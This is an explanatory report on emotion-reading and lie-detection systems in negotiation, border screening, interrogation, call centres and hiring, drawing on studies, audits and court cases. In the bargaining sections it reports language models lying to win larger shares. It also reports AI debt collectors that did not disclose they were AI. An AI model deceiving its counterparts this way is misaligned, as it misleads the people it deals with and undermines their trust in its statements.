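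4. It multiplies the signal by a weight that starts at 0.25 and rises if the participant tends to change tactics after the robot does.
5. It adds the result to the utility of the robot's last offer and adjusts for how the participant's own offers have been changing. A positive signal makes the robot hold firm, and a negative one makes it more willing to concede.
6. It blends this target with one based only on the time left. The time-based target counts for *t*², where *t* is the share of the ten minutes already used, so the face matters less and less.

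Suppose a participant's valence stays one unit above average while their arousal rises from average to one unit above it. The arrow turns 45 degrees, or 0.25 of a half-circle, and the length term is 0.29. The signal is therefore about +0.39, and the starting weight reduces it to 0.10. Halfway through the session, this weighted signal raises the robot's target by about 0.07.

The robot can apply this rule without identifying what the participant feels. If arousal rises by more than valence falls, the signal is positive, so the robot may hold firm against someone who is becoming angry.

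| | General face reader | Adaptive face reader |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's utility | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Participant's utility | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Participant's moves that were concessions | 28.1% | 37.4% |
| Robot's moves that were concessions | 38.9% | 38.9% |
| Rounds to reach agreement | 8.6 | 7.6 |

The robot's utility was 0.022 higher with the adaptive version than with the general one (95% interval 0.004 to 0.040), a gain of about 3%. The season was the least important issue in the negotiation, with a weight of 0.04, so the gain was worth roughly half the difference between the robot's best and worst seasons. Participants also conceded more often, making more offers that were worse for themselves and better for the robot than their previous offer. Neither their own utility nor the number of rounds clearly changed.

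The experiment compared two ways of reading faces but had no version of the robot that ignored them, so it doesn't show how much face reading as a whole is worth. The general face reader could have been useless or even harmful. If it was harmful, part of the gain came only from removing that harm.

The order of the sessions also makes the result less certain. In first sessions alone, the robot's utility averaged 0.75 with the adaptive reader and 0.74 with the general one, and the concession rates were 38.8% and 34.5%. The intervals for both differences included zero. Most of the overall difference in concessions came from people who met the adaptive robot first. Their rate fell from 38.8% to 22.1% in the second session, while the rate of those who met the general robot first barely changed, from 34.5% to 36.0%. This contrast could be due to chance, or bargaining with the adaptive robot may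 have affected how people treated the general one.

It is also unclear whether the adaptive version read faces better. Its arousal estimates were higher and had 5.7 times the variance, which could reflect better perception or only a differently scaled signal. Keskin and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no independent record of what participants felt. CLIFER also learned from labels that FaceChannel produced, so it could not learn to recognise an expression that FaceChannel missed altogether. The extra concessions did not statistically explain the robot's extra utility, so it is unclear how the robot earned it.

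### Reading emotion from words

Other emotion-aware negotiation agents need no camera. *EmoMAS* (2026) uses a language model to classify the emotion in its opponent's messages into seven categories, including neutral, and adapts the emotions its own messages express. The model receives the words along with the emotion label, so it is hard to tell how much the label adds.

*Towards Emotion-Aware Agents For Negotiation Dialogues* (Chawla, Clever and colleagues, 2021) tested whether emotional words and emoticons improve predictions based on a negotiator's age, gender and personality. It used 1,030 written negotiations in which pairs of people divided food, water and firewood for a camping trip. In Lewis (2023), *Let's Make a Deal*, Chawla said that emotion in the text improved predictions of how satisfied people were and how much they liked their partner. Those predictions are useful for a customer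 who may come back, but they are not predictions of the customer's reservation price.

Researchers studying faces in ordinary negotiations started out knowing even less. In 2019, Jared Curhan, who studies negotiation at MIT, was using emotion-tracking software on videos of practice negotiations. He told Kahn (2019), for *An Offer You Can't Refuse*, that "we don't know which emotional expressions are favorable and which aren't".

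### Offers and customer records

The other side's offers are often much better evidence than their face. If a buyer offers $65 for the mixer, the seller can rule out that it is worth only $60 to them, because a buyer who valued it at $60 would lose money if the seller accepted. A tell that is 65.6% accurate can't rule that out. Buyers know this and keep their offers low, but a misleading offer, unlike a fake frown, can lose them money if the seller accepts it. Camerer and colleagues found that a record of offers predicted failed deals about as well as the hidden amount did, which is consistent with offers being good evidence.

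A negotiator can also ask people what they want. *Pilot* (Chawla and Lucas, 2020) describes the agent that won that year's contest for programs that negotiate with people. The agent pressed its human partners to share some of their preferences before anyone made an offer, because earlier contests had shown that people tend to answer truthfully, and then based its offers on their answers. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) used a more cooperative design, in which pairs of people reached an agreement and then each talked to an AI system that tried to find a new deal both would prefer. Such a system gives people a reason to share preferences that they would have reason to hide from a seller's camera.

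Statistical methods can also do well without reading faces. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), Qian, Zhu and colleagues compared people, language models and custom Bayesian agents in a trading game. The Bayesian agents achieved 74–80% of the greatest possible joint gain, compared with 54–69% for people and GPT-4o. They did this by making aggressive proposals that the other players often refused, so the same approach might damage a relationship with a regular customer.

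Purchase and browsing records can make a tell redundant. Suppose, with invented figures, that each buyer's purchase record correctly shows 75% of the time whether the buyer values the mixer at $100 or $60. Setting the price by the record earns the seller an average of $67.50 per buyer. Suppose the seller also has a tell that is right 65.6% of the time, with errors independent of the record's. If the record indicates "high" and the tell indicates "low", there is still a 61% chance that the buyer values the mixer at $100, so asking $100 earns more on average than asking $60. If the record indicates "low" and the tell indicates "high", the chance is only 39%, so asking $60 earns more. The tell is worth nothing here because it never changes the price.

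If the seller already has a record of the buyer that is right 70% of the time, the same tell would add about $1.10 per buyer, less than half of the $2.80 it is worth alone. It would add even less if the tell and the record tended to be wrong about the same buyers. Tells should therefore matter most with strangers, about whom the seller has no records, but the software has also had no chance to learn strangers' faces.

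### Skilled bargaining without a camera

Using only text, language models can already gain an advantage over people. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had business students at the end of a negotiation course bargain with GPT-5, a 2025 model. Each side was given only its own preferences and best alternative to a deal. In a negotiation over the price of a property, GPT-5 won 60.3% of the total gain from the deal across a balanced set of 68 sessions. The students were always the sellers, so part of GPT-5's advantage might come from the roles.

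The result was different when the students negotiated a job offer with several terms instead of only a price. They had first been coached to trade one issue for another. Across 40 sessions, they won 53.8% of the gain and GPT-5 won 46.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. The coaching may have helped, but the task had also changed, so the two results don't show how much preparation helps.

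Some of the models' skill may come from bluffing. When Zhu, Cui and colleagues had models bargain with each other, those that lied more than their opponents tended to win a larger share. Lying was often more common when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a lie rate of about 50% in price-only negotiations and 23% in those with several issues.

Weaker models can be poor bargainers for reasons unrelated to reading the other side. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), people negotiating a sale usually settled at $230,000, the midpoint of the bargaining range, while GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini tended towards $225,000, the seller's limit. When acting as the seller, several small models often disclosed their reservation price early, although they were instructed not to, so a buyer could learn it without reading any tells.

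A better model can also be worth much more than the robot's adaptive face reader was. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. The stronger of two models, Claude Opus 4.5, sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Claude Haiku 4.5 did, and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are roughly 12–13% of the mean price, which was about $20. People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice, and rated their deals just as fair. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect.

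Other studies found smaller or less consistent benefits from better models. In retail price negotiations, buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more, according to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) simulated supply-chain deals and found that the split depended most on how patient the prompt told an agent to be. More capable buyers there tended to reach balanced deals and did not necessarily win more for their side. A company might therefore gain more by changing a sentence in its agent's prompt than by giving the agent a camera to read tells.

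### How people treat an AI bargainer

Companies already use AI to bargain with people. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) lists Walmart's negotiations with suppliers, a haggling bot for customers of the fashion retailer ASOS, and an agent for sellers on the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu. The Xianyu agent, described in *FishBargain* (2025), works from text. One part extracts prices from the conversation, another chooses the next move, and a third writes the reply.

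Fu and colleagues had people divide 100 points with either another person or a GPT-based agent, taking turns to make offers that lost value with each refusal. People offered more to human opponents than to the AI. They accepted unfair offers from the AI more readily when its earnings might go to another participant. The same paper describes an experiment by Chen and Huang in which human retailers negotiated with AI suppliers. The results mostly resembled those of negotiations between people, but the AI suppliers got higher prices when the retailers carried the risk of unsold stock and both sides could exchange only structured offers.

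*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) measured the effect of the AI label alone. The 2,234 participants played in groups of three, and at least two players had to agree on how to divide 12 points. The screen described each opponent as "Human" or "AI", but all were human. In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18% less per round, £0.725 compared with £0.879. They were left out of slightly more deals, but most of the gap came from worse terms in the deals they joined. Describing the AI as acting for a person did not clearly reduce the gap.

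A penalty of that size would be several times larger than the robot's 3% gain, although the two games are too different for a precise comparison. A player in a group of three can turn to someone else, whereas the bakery's buyer might have only one oven to bargain for. Even so, a seller who replaces a human negotiator with an emotion-reading agent should weigh the penalty for being seen as AI against the value of the readings. People may also react differently to friendliness or firmness from a machine than from a person, though *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed.

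### Do small gains matter at scale?

The case for using tells anyway is that software can apply a small advantage to every deal at little extra cost. Across a million mixer buyers, a gain of $2.80 each would come to $2.8 million. A seller that size could also quickly find out whether the gain was real and adjust the threshold to suit its customers. But the same system would drive away 172,000 people who would have paid $60, and some might not come back. If the seller haggled, the gain would shrink to $280,000.

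A company that makes more deals can gain more in total from reading tells. But the companies with the most deals also tend to have the best records of their customers' purchases and past offers, and they can use the strongest language models, so they usually have information that makes a tell redundant. Tells are therefore most useful to a business that meets many strangers, can read them well and can hold its prices firm.

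Such a business could measure the benefit by using the tell to set prices for one group of buyers but not for another. In the example with a 70% accurate record, where the tell adds $1.10, the seller would need about 5,000 buyers in each group for the margin of error to be as small as the gain.

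## What happens when interrogators and border guards use these systems?

When most of the people a border agency interviews are honest, even a fairly accurate lie detector will mostly flag honest people. Suppose 50 of 1,000 interviewees lie, and the agency's software correctly classifies 71% of liars and 71% of honest people, which is close to the best scores of recent systems on unfamiliar recordings. The software would flag about 35 of the liars and 276 of the 950 honest people, so only about one in nine of the people flagged would be lying.

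The share of correct flags rises with the base rate as well as with the software's accuracy:

| Interviewees who lie | Flags that are correct, 71% accuracy | Flags that are correct, 85% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 5% | 11% | 23% |
| 20% | 38% | 59% |
| 50% | 71% | 85% |

Most flags are wrong whenever the share of liars is smaller than the software's error rate. At 71% accuracy, 29% of interviewees would have to lie before a flag was as likely to be right as wrong. The share may be that high among suspects police already have evidence against, but it probably isn't among ordinary travellers at a border. A guard also learns little from a clean result, which in the first example lowers the chance that a person is lying from 5% to about 2%.

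### Watching for stress at airports

The US airport programme SPOT (Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques) used trained officers rather than software, but it also inferred hidden intentions from visible stress. The Transportation Security Administration began testing it in 2003 and had about 3,000 behaviour detection officers at 176 airports by 2012. *Aviation Security* (2013), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, puts the cost from 2007 at about $900 million.

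Officers learned 94 signs of states such as stress, fear and deception, and usually watched each passenger for less than 30 seconds. Each sign was worth points, and officers searched and talked to anyone whose total passed a threshold. The search and conversation took 13 minutes on average. If the total then passed a second threshold, or the officers found something such as a forged document, they called the police.

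Over two years at 49 airports, officers referred about 61,000 passengers for this extra screening and about 8,700 of those to the police. The police arrested 365, or 0.6% of the 61,000. The recorded reasons for arrest included outstanding warrants, suspected drugs and undeclared currency. Air marshals forwarded 50 to 60 referrals to other agencies to check for links to terrorism, but TSA officials said they rarely heard the results of such investigations.

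A low arrest rate doesn't prove that the method failed, because high-risk passengers may be extremely rare. The Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, therefore compared SPOT with random selection. Its 2011 study found that SPOT was 4 to 52 times more likely to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on the definition of high risk.

GAO rejected that result because the two groups of passengers did not get the same treatment. Passengers chosen by SPOT had already passed the first points threshold when questioning began, while those chosen at random started with few points or none. Both groups needed the same total before officers called the police, so the SPOT passengers were more likely to meet police, who could arrest them. The officers also knew who had been chosen at random and may have searched them less carefully. At one airport, the selection was not truly random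 because officers called out whatever number came to mind.

The department stood by its study and accused GAO of introducing errors when it reanalysed the data. GAO replied that it had used the same techniques and then extended the analysis to all the referrals. It found that 18 of 41 behavioural signs were associated with at least one high-risk outcome, compared with 14 in the original study. But GAO considered the underlying records too unreliable to support either figure, partly because the database had room for only eight behaviours per passenger.

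GAO also describes a small study of a similar programme in another country. Passengers whom officers chose for their behaviour were more likely than randomly chosen ones to face further questioning. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared the passengers chosen for their behaviour with others who had similar physical attributes. The researchers concluded that the original difference came more from profiling than from reading behaviour.

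TSA later cut the programme's funding and shortened its list of signs. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found valid evidence for only 8 of the 36 signs on the new list. TSA had cited 178 sources, but 137 of them were items such as news articles, opinion pieces and screenshots of medical websites. Another GAO review that year found that TSA had effectiveness data for its sniffer dogs and baggage screening but still had none for behaviour detection.

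### Voice stress analysis in a jail

Makers of voice stress analysis software say it picks up tiny tremors in the voice caused by the stress of hiding something. One manufacturer said more than 1,400 US law enforcement agencies used its product, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Voice Stress Analysis* (2008).

Damphousse, Pointon and colleagues (2007), in *Assessing the Validity of Voice Stress Analysis Tools in a Jail Setting*, tested two of the most popular voice stress programs on 319 people who had just arrived at an Oklahoma jail. They asked each person about recent use of five drugs and then took a urine sample. This is a much better test than most, because the arrestees had a reason to lie and the urine showed who had lied.

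On average, the programs flagged 15% of the lies and 8.5% of the truthful answers. The National Institute of Justice, which funded the study, puts their overall accuracy at about 50%, no better than chance. One of the programs flagged 94 of the 844 answers that the researchers pooled, and only 16 of those 94 were lies. It classified 83% of the answers correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would have classified 90% correctly.

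The UK's Department for Work and Pensions similarly tested a voice analysis product for three years and spent £2.4 million before deciding that it was not useful (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, *The politics of deceptive borders*, 2019). Such findings have not ended police use. In 2020 the Israeli company Nemesysco said that police in New York and sheriffs in the Midwest were using its voice analysis to interview suspects (MIT Technology Review, *Lie detectors have always been suspect. AI has made the problem worse*, 2020).

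### How a test that fails can still produce confessions

The jail study also suggests why police might find such software useful. Of the 215 arrestees who tested positive for at least one drug, only 30 (14%) had denied all drug use. In a 2003 survey at the same jail, without the software, 49 of 122 (40%) had. Both groups knew a urine test would follow, but only the later group thought a computer was also checking their answers. Psychologists call this the bogus pipeline effect, in which people are more honest when they believe their lies can be detected, even if they can't be.

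The size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers did not assign arrestees to the two groups at random. The two groups' interviews took place years apart and in different parts of the building, and the later survey was much shorter. The share of marijuana users who denied using it fell from 33% to 11%, but the share of cocaine users who denied using it fell only from 52% to 46%. The software may therefore have encouraged people mainly to admit the less serious offence.

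An investigator can use the same belief more aggressively by telling a suspect that the computer has caught them lying. Damphousse and colleagues say that police officers who report that voice stress analysis works generally mean that it got them a confession this way. A guilty suspect may decide that further denial is pointless. But an innocent suspect who trusts the machine may start to doubt their own memory. The researchers mention several well-known cases in which suspects seem to have confessed to crimes they had not committed, and say that such people usually conclude they must have forgotten the crime.

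A hypothetical example shows how a useless machine can gain a good reputation. Suppose police question 200 suspects, half of them guilty, and the machine randomly flags 50 of the guilty and 50 of the innocent. Investigators press everyone it flagged, and 15 of the guilty and 2 of the innocent confess. All 17 confessions, including the two false ones, seem to confirm that the machine was right. Nobody counts the 50 guilty suspects it missed as errors, because those suspects have no reason to come forward.

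A false reading can help convict someone who never confesses. In 2006 police in New Jersey accused Emmanuel Mervilus of a robbery, and he offered to take a polygraph test to prove his innocence. His mother died in the days before the test. He was distraught and anxious when he took it, and he failed. The police refused to let him try again. The examiner told the jury that the device was a reliable "truth indicator", and the judge sentenced Mervilus to 11 years. An appeals court later found that misplaced faith in the polygraph had swayed the jury, and threw out the conviction after he had served more than three years. At the retrial in 2013, the jury acquitted him in 40 minutes.

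### The EU's interview with an avatar

The European Union spent €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl, a research project to speed up checks on non-EU travellers at land borders. Before the journey, a traveller would answer questions from an animated border guard while a webcam recorded their face. Software would score the answers for deception, and a human guard would question anyone with a suspicious score. The project tested the system on volunteers in Hungary, Greece and Latvia until 2019.

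O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018), who developed one such system, make a reasonable case for automation in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*. They argue that human observers get tired and disagree with each other, and that guards have too little time to interview every traveller properly. They accept that no single gesture reveals a lie, so their software takes 38 measurements of the face, such as whether each eye is open, half-closed or closed, and summarises them in one-second slices. A neural network scores each slice from −1 (truthful) to +1 (deceptive), and an answer's score is the average of its slices. Scores between −0.05 and +0.05 count as unknown.

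The researchers trained and tested it on 32 volunteers, who each packed a suitcase and answered 13 questions. The 15 truthful volunteers used their own identities and packed harmless items. The 17 deceptive ones used false identities and packed a forbidden item, such as soap powder standing in for drugs. The researchers trained the network on 30 people at a time and tested it on the other two, one from each group. Over nine such tests, accuracy averaged 76% for truthful people and 74% for deceptive ones. Accuracy was above 95% when slices from the same people appeared in both the training and the test data, which suggests that a network can do much better on people in its training data.

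Accuracy for individual volunteers ranged from 10% to 100%. The average for deceptive people is based on only nine results and has a rough 95% range of 47% to 100%, so chance alone could explain that average.

The network may also have learned to treat women as more likely to be deceptive. Seven of the ten women were in the deceptive group, and Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik note that gender was one of the 38 inputs, so a network could improve its score this way. The test results fit that pattern. Accuracy averaged 87% for the deceptive women and 57% for the deceptive men. Only one truthful woman was tested, and accuracy for her was 38%, compared with an average of 80% for truthful men. The samples are too small to prove a bias, but the results are a good reason to check for one before using the software on travellers.

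Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik calculate that even if the reported accuracy is correct, and 50 of 1,000 travellers lied, the system would flag about 37 of the liars and 232 honest travellers. About one in seven flagged travellers would be lying.

The Intercept (2019) sent a reporter to try the system at the Serbian-Hungarian border. She answered all 16 questions honestly, and the software marked four of her answers as false. A Hungarian policeman said the result meant she should face further checks, though nobody carried them out. One person's result is weak evidence about accuracy, but her experience shows how hard a mistake would be to challenge, because the system did not normally show travellers their results. The Intercept got hers only by making a formal request under European privacy law.

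### The court case over the documents

Outsiders also had trouble examining the project. In November 2018 Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, asked for its documents, including the ethics adviser's first report. Karathanasis explains in *EU iBorderCtrl* that the EU agency in charge withheld many of them to protect the commercial interests of the companies and universities involved. Breyer sued, and in December 2021 the EU's General Court ruled that the agency had not fully examined his request for documents about the project's authorisation and should have released more about how the project was carried out.

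Breyer appealed for the rest and lost in September 2023. But the Court of Justice corrected part of the lower court's reasoning, according to the law firm De Bandt's *Breyer Case*. The General Court had noted that the project's participants were legally required to respect fundamental rights. The Court of Justice held that this requirement doesn't show that they complied, and so can't justify denying the public a chance to check. It still dismissed the appeal because the lower court's decision did not depend on that argument.

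In *Breyer's lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research*, the politician Patrick Breyer says the released pages prove that everyone involved knew that using the lie detector would be illegal and unethical. Breyer is a party to the case, and his claim is hard to check because much of the legal and ethical assessment remains blacked out.

### A kiosk and an eye tracker

AVATAR, a kiosk developed at the University of Arizona with US government money, also interviews travellers through a screen. It analyses each person's face, body and voice to produce a credibility score. Researchers have tested it at US airports and on the southern US border, and tried an early version with EU border guards in 2012. Its developers then founded a company, Discern Science, to sell a similar kiosk to airports.

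EyeDetect, from the Utah company Converus, measures how much a person's pupils widen as they answer questions. The theory is that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth, and that this effort widens the pupils. Police departments in Salt Lake City and in Columbus, Georgia, have used it to screen job applicants.

Discern and Converus both claim an accuracy of about 85%. MIT Technology Review reported in 2020 that nobody had independently replicated Discern's results. Converus cited studies with up to 150 people, but the psychologist Charles Honts, who sat on its advisory board, said that most of the data came from one laboratory and that he would be reluctant to use the test in the field. Even if the systems were 85% accurate at a border, fewer than one in four flagged travellers would be lying if 5% of all travellers lie.

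The two companies disagree with their critics less than their advertising suggests. Judee Burgoon, a researcher at Discern, said that such systems "cannot directly measure deceit" and that anyone selling a straightforward lie detector is a charlatan. But Discern's website described its algorithms as scientifically proven to detect deception better than any alternative. A border agency that relied on the website would expect much more of the kiosk than Discern's own researchers do.

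### What people do with a machine's verdict

Having a person make the final decision, which developers often cite as a safeguard, protects against errors only if that person can tell when the machine is wrong.

One experiment used 1,640 true and false answers about people's plans. A classifier working alone was right 69% of the time. When human judges saw its verdict and could overrule it completely, accuracy fell to chance. Judges who could only adjust the verdict within set limits did not improve accuracy either. The likely reason is that people tend to assume others are honest, so they reject correct accusations.

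People can also be too quick to accept an algorithm's prediction that someone is lying. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) report an experiment in which participants decided, with money at stake, whether to accuse someone of lying. Participants rarely made accusations without an algorithm. When a lie-detection algorithm was available, only a minority asked for its prediction, but those who did consistently relied on it. They were more willing to accuse someone when the algorithm predicted a lie than people who received the prediction without asking.

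These results are compatible. The machine's influence seems to depend on how people come to use it, and border guards and detectives are in a different position from either group. They may already be more suspicious than volunteers, and an agency that has paid for a system may expect them to act on its output. Timing could matter too, since iBorderCtrl was designed to give guards a score before they met the traveller, and early warnings had more influence in the *Golden Balls* experiment.

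### Could they still be useful for screening?

Defenders of these systems say that a flag only needs to help guards decide whom to question further. This argument has some merit. In the example at the start, the software flags 311 people, about 35 of whom are lying. If guards instead chose 311 travellers at random, only about 16 would be lying, on average. The software would therefore more than double the number of liars who face a second check.

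Whether that is worthwhile depends on the second check. If guards can open a suitcase or verify a passport, they can clear an honest traveller with some confidence. Checking the 276 honest travellers would take about 60 hours at SPOT's average of 13 minutes each. But if the second check is only another conversation, the guards must again judge lies by impression, which people do barely better than chance. The calculation also assumes the software stays 71% accurate at a real border, which none of the deployments described here has shown.

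Deterrence is a more plausible benefit, since the jail study suggests that a machine can make people more honest without being accurate. But the effect depends on people believing the machine works, and the National Institute of Justice says it may fade as word of the poor results spreads. An experienced smuggler is more likely to have heard about those results than a nervous first-time traveller. An agency that wanted to keep the effect would have a reason to hide its test results, which would make it harder for a wrongly flagged person to defend themselves.

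The best argument for software is probably consistency, since a program can at least give the same score when it gets the same video twice. In GAO's audit of SPOT, officers' referrals ranged from 0 to 26 per 160 hours worked, and at least 76 officers were not involved in any referral in two years. Of 25 officers interviewed, 21 said that some of the signs were subjective.

But consistency disappears if people still have to interpret the output. In the jail study, researchers who had a week of training from each manufacturer judged the same recordings as the manufacturers' own experts. The correlation between their verdicts ranged from 0.11 to 0.52, well below the 0.80 the researchers had expected. Fully automatic scoring would avoid that problem, but if iBorderCtrl's network did treat women as more suspicious, for example, it would do so at every border crossing that used it. However, an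 auditor with access to the software could find such a bias much more easily than the separate prejudices of 3,000 officers.

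## How do sales, call-centre and hiring systems use emotional readings?

Companies use emotional readings to choose which customers to call back, to prompt employees during calls and to score job applicants. Mistakes often do less harm here than at a border. If software wrongly labels a customer as annoyed, the customer may only hear an unnecessary apology from the call-centre agent, but a job applicant can lose much more from a wrong reading.

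### What the products do

Live prompting software estimates a customer's emotion from their voice and words, then advises the employee during the call. DATAMARK, which runs call centres for other companies, describes such a system in *When Customer Emotions Cost Millions*. Its client was a fuel company whose customers were unhappy after one in three escalated calls, and some had threatened to switch brands. The software summarised calls and detected emotions so that agents could change their approach before a call escalated. DATAMARK mentions no control group, and complaints might have fallen without the software, because companies tend to buy such tools after a bad period. This client's agents had also been struggling with changing rules and new promotions.

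Other products replace the employee. CallHippo sells a voice agent that adapts its replies to the caller's tone and, according to *AI Voice Agent Emotion Recognition*, updates an emotional profile of each customer for future conversations. The company claims 92% accuracy, but that figure means little unless we know the emotion categories, how common each one was and who labelled the calls. The stored profile may matter more than the accuracy claim to a customer who is negotiating, because it lets the software compare their voice with their earlier calls.

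Call Center Studio's *Empathy in the age of AI* says that emotional intelligence in call centres reduces the number of customers who leave, but that a person still has to work out why a customer is frustrated.

On video sales calls, software can combine signs such as where a buyer looks, how much their face moves and how long they talk into an "engagement" score. SiliconANGLE (2022) reported that Zoom was considering emotion AI features and that the privacy group Fight for the Future was campaigning against them. Engagement is a poor guide to what a buyer will pay. The bakery's buyer might look away to compare a rival's quote on a second screen, and the software could wrongly score this as boredom.

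PolygrAI displays a "deception risk" in real time. It analyses facial expressions, blinking, tone and word choice, and its users include recruiters, sales teams and insurers (McQuarrie, 2024, *PolygrAI Provides Real-Time Deception Risk Assessment & Analysis*). The best research systems of 2026 were right about 70% of the time on unfamiliar recordings, so a recruiter should want independent tests before trusting such a score.

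Some similar-sounding workplace products don't read emotions. Burger King's headset assistant, Patty, tracks whether cashiers say "please" and "thank you", according to KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026). A manager can check that against the recording, unlike a label such as "insincere".

### Budapest Bank's list of angry customers

Budapest Bank recorded all its customer service calls. Each night, software searched the new recordings for keywords, estimated each customer's emotional state, and ranked customers by how likely they were to be angry or dissatisfied. Employees used the list to choose whom to call back. The software kept the results with the recordings for 45 days. The Hungarian data protection authority, NAIH, learned of the analysis during a separate procedure, according to its summary in the EDPB's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial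 Intelligence* (2022). Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022) reports that NAIH's investigation covered May 2018 to September 2021.

The bank wanted to prevent complaints, keep customers and monitor call quality. It also used the results to rate its call-handling staff. Its legal basis was "legitimate interest", which under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to use personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. The company must assess this, and people can object.

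NAIH found that the bank had not done this properly. CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI* reports that the privacy notice mentioned quality assurance and complaint prevention but gave no real information about voice analysis. Customers could hardly object to something they didn't know about, and the bank had no technical way to let them. The bank's own assessment classed the analysis as high-risk but offered no effective way to reduce the risk. The bank also treated its separate purposes as one, although keeping a customer and rating an employee affect different people and need separate justifications.

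In February 2022 NAIH fined the bank 250 million forints, about €650,000, and ordered it to stop analysing customers' emotions. The bank could continue the rest of the processing only if it complied with the GDPR. CMS says NAIH hinted that similar systems would need each customer's free and informed consent, though it did not rule that AI analysis of calls is always unlawful. A court later upheld the decision, according to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025). CMS still lists the fine as Hungary's largest under the GDPR.

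The ruling does not show that the ranking was useless, since it could beat random selection at finding customers who planned to leave even if most of those near the top were staying. But anger is an imperfect sign that a customer intends to leave. A customer who has calmly accepted a better offer elsewhere would rank low, while one who shouts about a lost card may have no plans to move. A company could also use the same calls and software to bargain, by offering discounts only to customers who sound ready to leave, though NAIH's summary does not accuse Budapest Bank of this.

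### Why HireVue stopped scoring faces

HireVue's customers ask job applicants to record answers to a standard set of questions, and can have an algorithm score the recordings to predict job performance directly. HireVue said that facial expressions made up 10% to 30% of an applicant's score, according to *Consumer Cases* by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group. EPIC complained to the Federal Trade Commission in 2019 that the tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias.

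Maurer (2021) reports in *HireVue discontinues facial analysis screening* that HireVue stopped using facial analysis in March 2020 and announced the decision the following January. In *Industry leadership*, HireVue's chief data scientist, Zuloaga (2021), gave improvements in language analysis as the main reason. Once the algorithm had an applicant's words, nonverbal data added no significant predictive power.

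Zuloaga told Kahn (2021, *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*) that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and only 4% even for jobs with a lot of customer contact, where an applicant's manner might matter to the work. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, told Kahn that this contribution wasn't worth having, given people's concerns about bias.

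Facial expressions can have a large effect on an applicant's score while adding almost nothing to its accuracy. Suppose they count for 20% of the score, and two applicants give equally good answers. If one gets 80 out of 100 for facial expressions and the other gets 40, their total scores differ by eight points. That could decide who gets an interview with a person, even if facial expressions barely predict how well someone would do the job.

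These figures come from HireVue, which had a reason to play down a feature it had just dropped. But HireVue was also in effect admitting that it had scored applicants on something of little value, which makes the figures more believable than most companies' claims about their own products.

Some sources of unfairness remained after HireVue dropped facial analysis. An outside audit, which the company commissioned and published at the same time, found no operational risks in the one assessment it examined, but recommended checking for bias against different accents. Minority applicants were also more likely to give very short answers, which the system had trouble scoring. A US lawsuit has since argued that scored video interviews can amount to lie-detector tests.

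### Microsoft's narrower withdrawal

Microsoft withdrew emotion recognition from Azure Face, a service that lets other companies add face analysis to their software, for a different reason. In *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* (2022), Microsoft said that experts did not agree on what "emotions" are, and that the link between expressions and emotions did not hold across uses, regions and groups of people. The second point is close to the generalizability condition that Barrett and colleagues set. Microsoft also cited privacy and the risk that customers would use the labels to discriminate or to deny people services.

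New customers lost access to the feature on 21 June 2022, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using it. Microsoft also withdrew estimates of attributes such as age, gender and smiling, even though software can detect smiles fairly reliably. A general-purpose service is hard to police because its provider can't easily tell whether a customer uses smile detection to take better photographs or to rate waiters.

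Microsoft kept these capabilities for accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people. The Emotional AI Lab, an academic group, pointed out in its *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* that the retirement covered only Azure Face. Microsoft promised careful analysis of other systems that infer emotions, which the group considered a much weaker commitment.

### Do emotional readings increase sales?

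The closest controlled evidence is *Half human, half machine* (Henkel, Bromuri and colleagues, 2020), a field study of 2,459 calls. Some call-centre employees in financial services had software that recognised emotions in customers' voices, and others worked without it. Those with the software managed customers' emotions more effectively, for example by calming someone who was angry. This success improved their own mood, although the stress of using the software partly offset the benefit.

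But the study is about emotions during a call rather than money. Its hypotheses also concern success as employees perceived it, which the software helped them judge. If the screen wrongly shows that a customer has calmed down, the employee may still feel successful.

There seems to be no public controlled trial showing that emotional readings increase sales, customer retention or prices, though companies may have run their own. The largest commercial effects come from experiments on the emotions that AI displays. In *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations*, a loan-collection firm randomly assigned borrowers to human collectors or to AI agents that did not reveal they were AI. The AI collected 49% to 94% more than the humans when it was pleasant to borrowers who were slightly late and stern with those who were repeatedly late. With the wrong tone, it did worse than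 the humans because it stuck to its instructions. The firm could choose the right tone from a borrower's payment record, without reading anyone's feelings.

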